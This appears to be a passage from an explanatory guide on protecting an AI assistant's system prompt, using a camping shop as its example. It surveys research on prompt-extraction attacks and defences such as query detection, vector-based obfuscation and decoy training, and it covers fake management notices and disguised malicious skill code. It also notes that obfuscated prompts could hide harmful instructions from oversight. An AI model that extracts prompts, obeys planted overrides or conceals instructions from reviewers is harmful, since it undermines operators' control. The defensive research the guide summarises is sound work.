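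Another approach is to look for suspicious requests instead of leaked text. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence called AdvGuard, which first checks each message for signs that the user is trying to extract the system prompt. It then links related messages in a session, which can expose an attacker who keeps rewording the same request. AdvGuard took about 33 milliseconds per message and flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages in the main tests. It isn't designed to catch an attacker who spreads the requests across several accounts.

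### Prompts that nobody can read

A more radical defence is to replace the prompt with something that has the same effect on the model but means nothing to a person. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, first tried this with strings of ordinary tokens, which looked like nonsense but still contained clues to the original prompt. For example, the replacement for an instruction to use a pirate accent included the words "Speak pirate tone".

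They then replaced the text with learned vectors, which are embeddings that don't correspond to any token. Starting from random vectors v, the researchers adjusted them so that the model's replies matched those it gave with the original prompt s:

v* = arg min Σᵤ ℓ(s, v, u)

The sum covers a set of sample user messages u, and ℓ measures how much the model's output differs between the two prompts.

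None of 105 extraction requests recovered the original text of the obfuscated prompts. When the pirate prompt was in ordinary text, an average of 15.5 of the 105 requests leaked it word for word. An attacker with full access to the model and the vectors could recover fragments such as "pirate accent", but not the full instructions. However, these prompts were only about ten tokens long, and the team tested a single 8-billion-parameter model. They also obfuscated a much longer prompt from a custom GPT and largely preserved its effect, but did not run the extraction tests on it.

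ProxyPrompt adds a second goal. It also trains the vectors so that a request for the system prompt produces a decoy, such as an order to stop stealing prompts:

v* = arg min [ L_use(v) + L_decoy(v) ]

L_use is low when ordinary replies stay the same, and L_decoy is low when the model answers an extraction request with the decoy. Minimizing both protected 94.7% of the 264 combinations, compared with 81.1% when Zhuang and colleagues left out L_decoy. The 14 prompts that leaked were all for simple classification tasks, and the leaks revealed only the task's general purpose.

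Prompt Obfuscation has mostly held up against later attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Nayan and colleagues tested it with two such attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, on four small models. On a scale where 1 means the attacker recovered the prompt text, the models scored 0.74 to 0.98 without a defence. With Prompt Obfuscation, the highest score was 0.14, for LeakAgent on Qwen2.5. With an output filter, the highest was 0.33. These results don't show how well the method would protect a long prompt on a leading model.

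Yang and colleagues found that the replacement prompts also made the models less useful. They used 50 realistic system prompts and had a language model score the results from 1 to 10. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for SysVec and PromptKeeper. SysVec, introduced in *You Can't Steal Nothing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces the prompt with vectors inside the model. PromptKeeper checks each reply for statistical signs of a leak.

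| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Response quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Most protective of four changes to the prompt's wording | 5.63 | 7.42 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |

Both Pape and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues had reported little or no loss of usefulness. Yang and colleagues did find a loss in their tests, and they attribute it to the variety of behaviour in real prompts, which a limited set of sample messages can't fully cover. This would be a serious problem for the camping shop, because the vectors might not preserve its refund limit at all if none of the sample messages asked for a large refund.

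AREA, the paper's own method, keeps the original prompt and adds learned vectors after the secrecy instruction to increase the model's attention to that instruction. It leaked about as little as Prompt Obfuscation and SysVec, and improved usability by more than 33% on average.

A shop that rents a model through an ordinary API can't use any of these vector methods itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that such APIs accept system prompts only as text, while ProxyPrompt requires access to the model's internals. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that providers could offer the method as a service.

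Obfuscation also preserves the assistant's behaviour, so customers could still work out the refund limit by trial and error. *PTP* (2026) discusses methods that reconstruct prompts from a model's ordinary replies, which might recover some of an obfuscated prompt's meaning. Hiding the prompt also does not stop a fake management notice from overriding it.

### Keeping track of changes

The shop's staff would find it hard to review a prompt made of vectors. They would need to keep the original text, review changes to it, and repeat the training after each edit. Zhuang and colleagues also warn that developers could use ProxyPrompt to hide harmful instructions from oversight.

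With an ordinary text prompt, the shop can record who wrote each block, who approved it, when it last changed and why it is there. Many lines are fixes for old problems, and an employee who doesn't know the reason for a rule might delete one that still prevents a costly mistake, or keep one that the current model no longer needs.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes a stronger record for the whole context. A hash, a kind of checksum, links each entry to the one before it, so changing an earlier entry breaks the chain. Tool results also carry digital signatures, which an attacker can't forge without the private key. The shop could use such signatures for its prompt blocks and tool descriptions. A signature would show that the courier supplied a description and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the description was harmless.

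Someone other than the author should therefore review each change. The reviewer should check the complete prompt the model will receive, because a new line can contradict a rule in another file, and should display any invisible characters. Scripts in skills need a separate check, and even that may miss an attack. *PhantomSkill* (2026) describes a way to rewrite malicious code so that it is hard to recognise as malware.

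The shop should also rerun its attack tests after every edit, since even a harmless new rule can make the model neglect an old one. The tests should include fake management notices, extraction requests and honest customers asking for refunds of more than $100. To test the prompt itself, the shop should record what the model tries to do before the refund function checks it. The function would block every bad refund, so the final results alone wouldn't show that an edit had weakened the prompt.

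If 300 independent attacks all fail, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%. It should repeat the tests when it changes the model, a tool description or a skill, even if nobody has edited the main prompt.

### When cutting goes too far

Shortening a prompt can make a model less accurate. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy from 72% to 90% on tools with complicated inputs. The examples showed details that a formal definition leaves out, such as how to write a date or when to fill in an optional field. If the shop cut such examples to save tokens, its assistant might send a replacement tent to the wrong address.

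Removing security instructions could make the system less secure, since they were the most effective defence in *INFUSE*. Code can enforce a refund limit, but it can't easily replace an instruction to treat requests in emails with suspicion.

Less capable models may also need more guidance. When Anthropic cut over 80% of Claude Code's main instructions, it kept a much longer prompt for its smaller models. This is only indirect evidence, because Anthropic didn't publish a comparison of how those models perform with each prompt.

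The shop can test cuts by removing one block at a time, then rerunning its attack tests and a set of ordinary customer requests. If it later switches to a cheaper model, it should test adding the removed blocks back, because the new model may need them.
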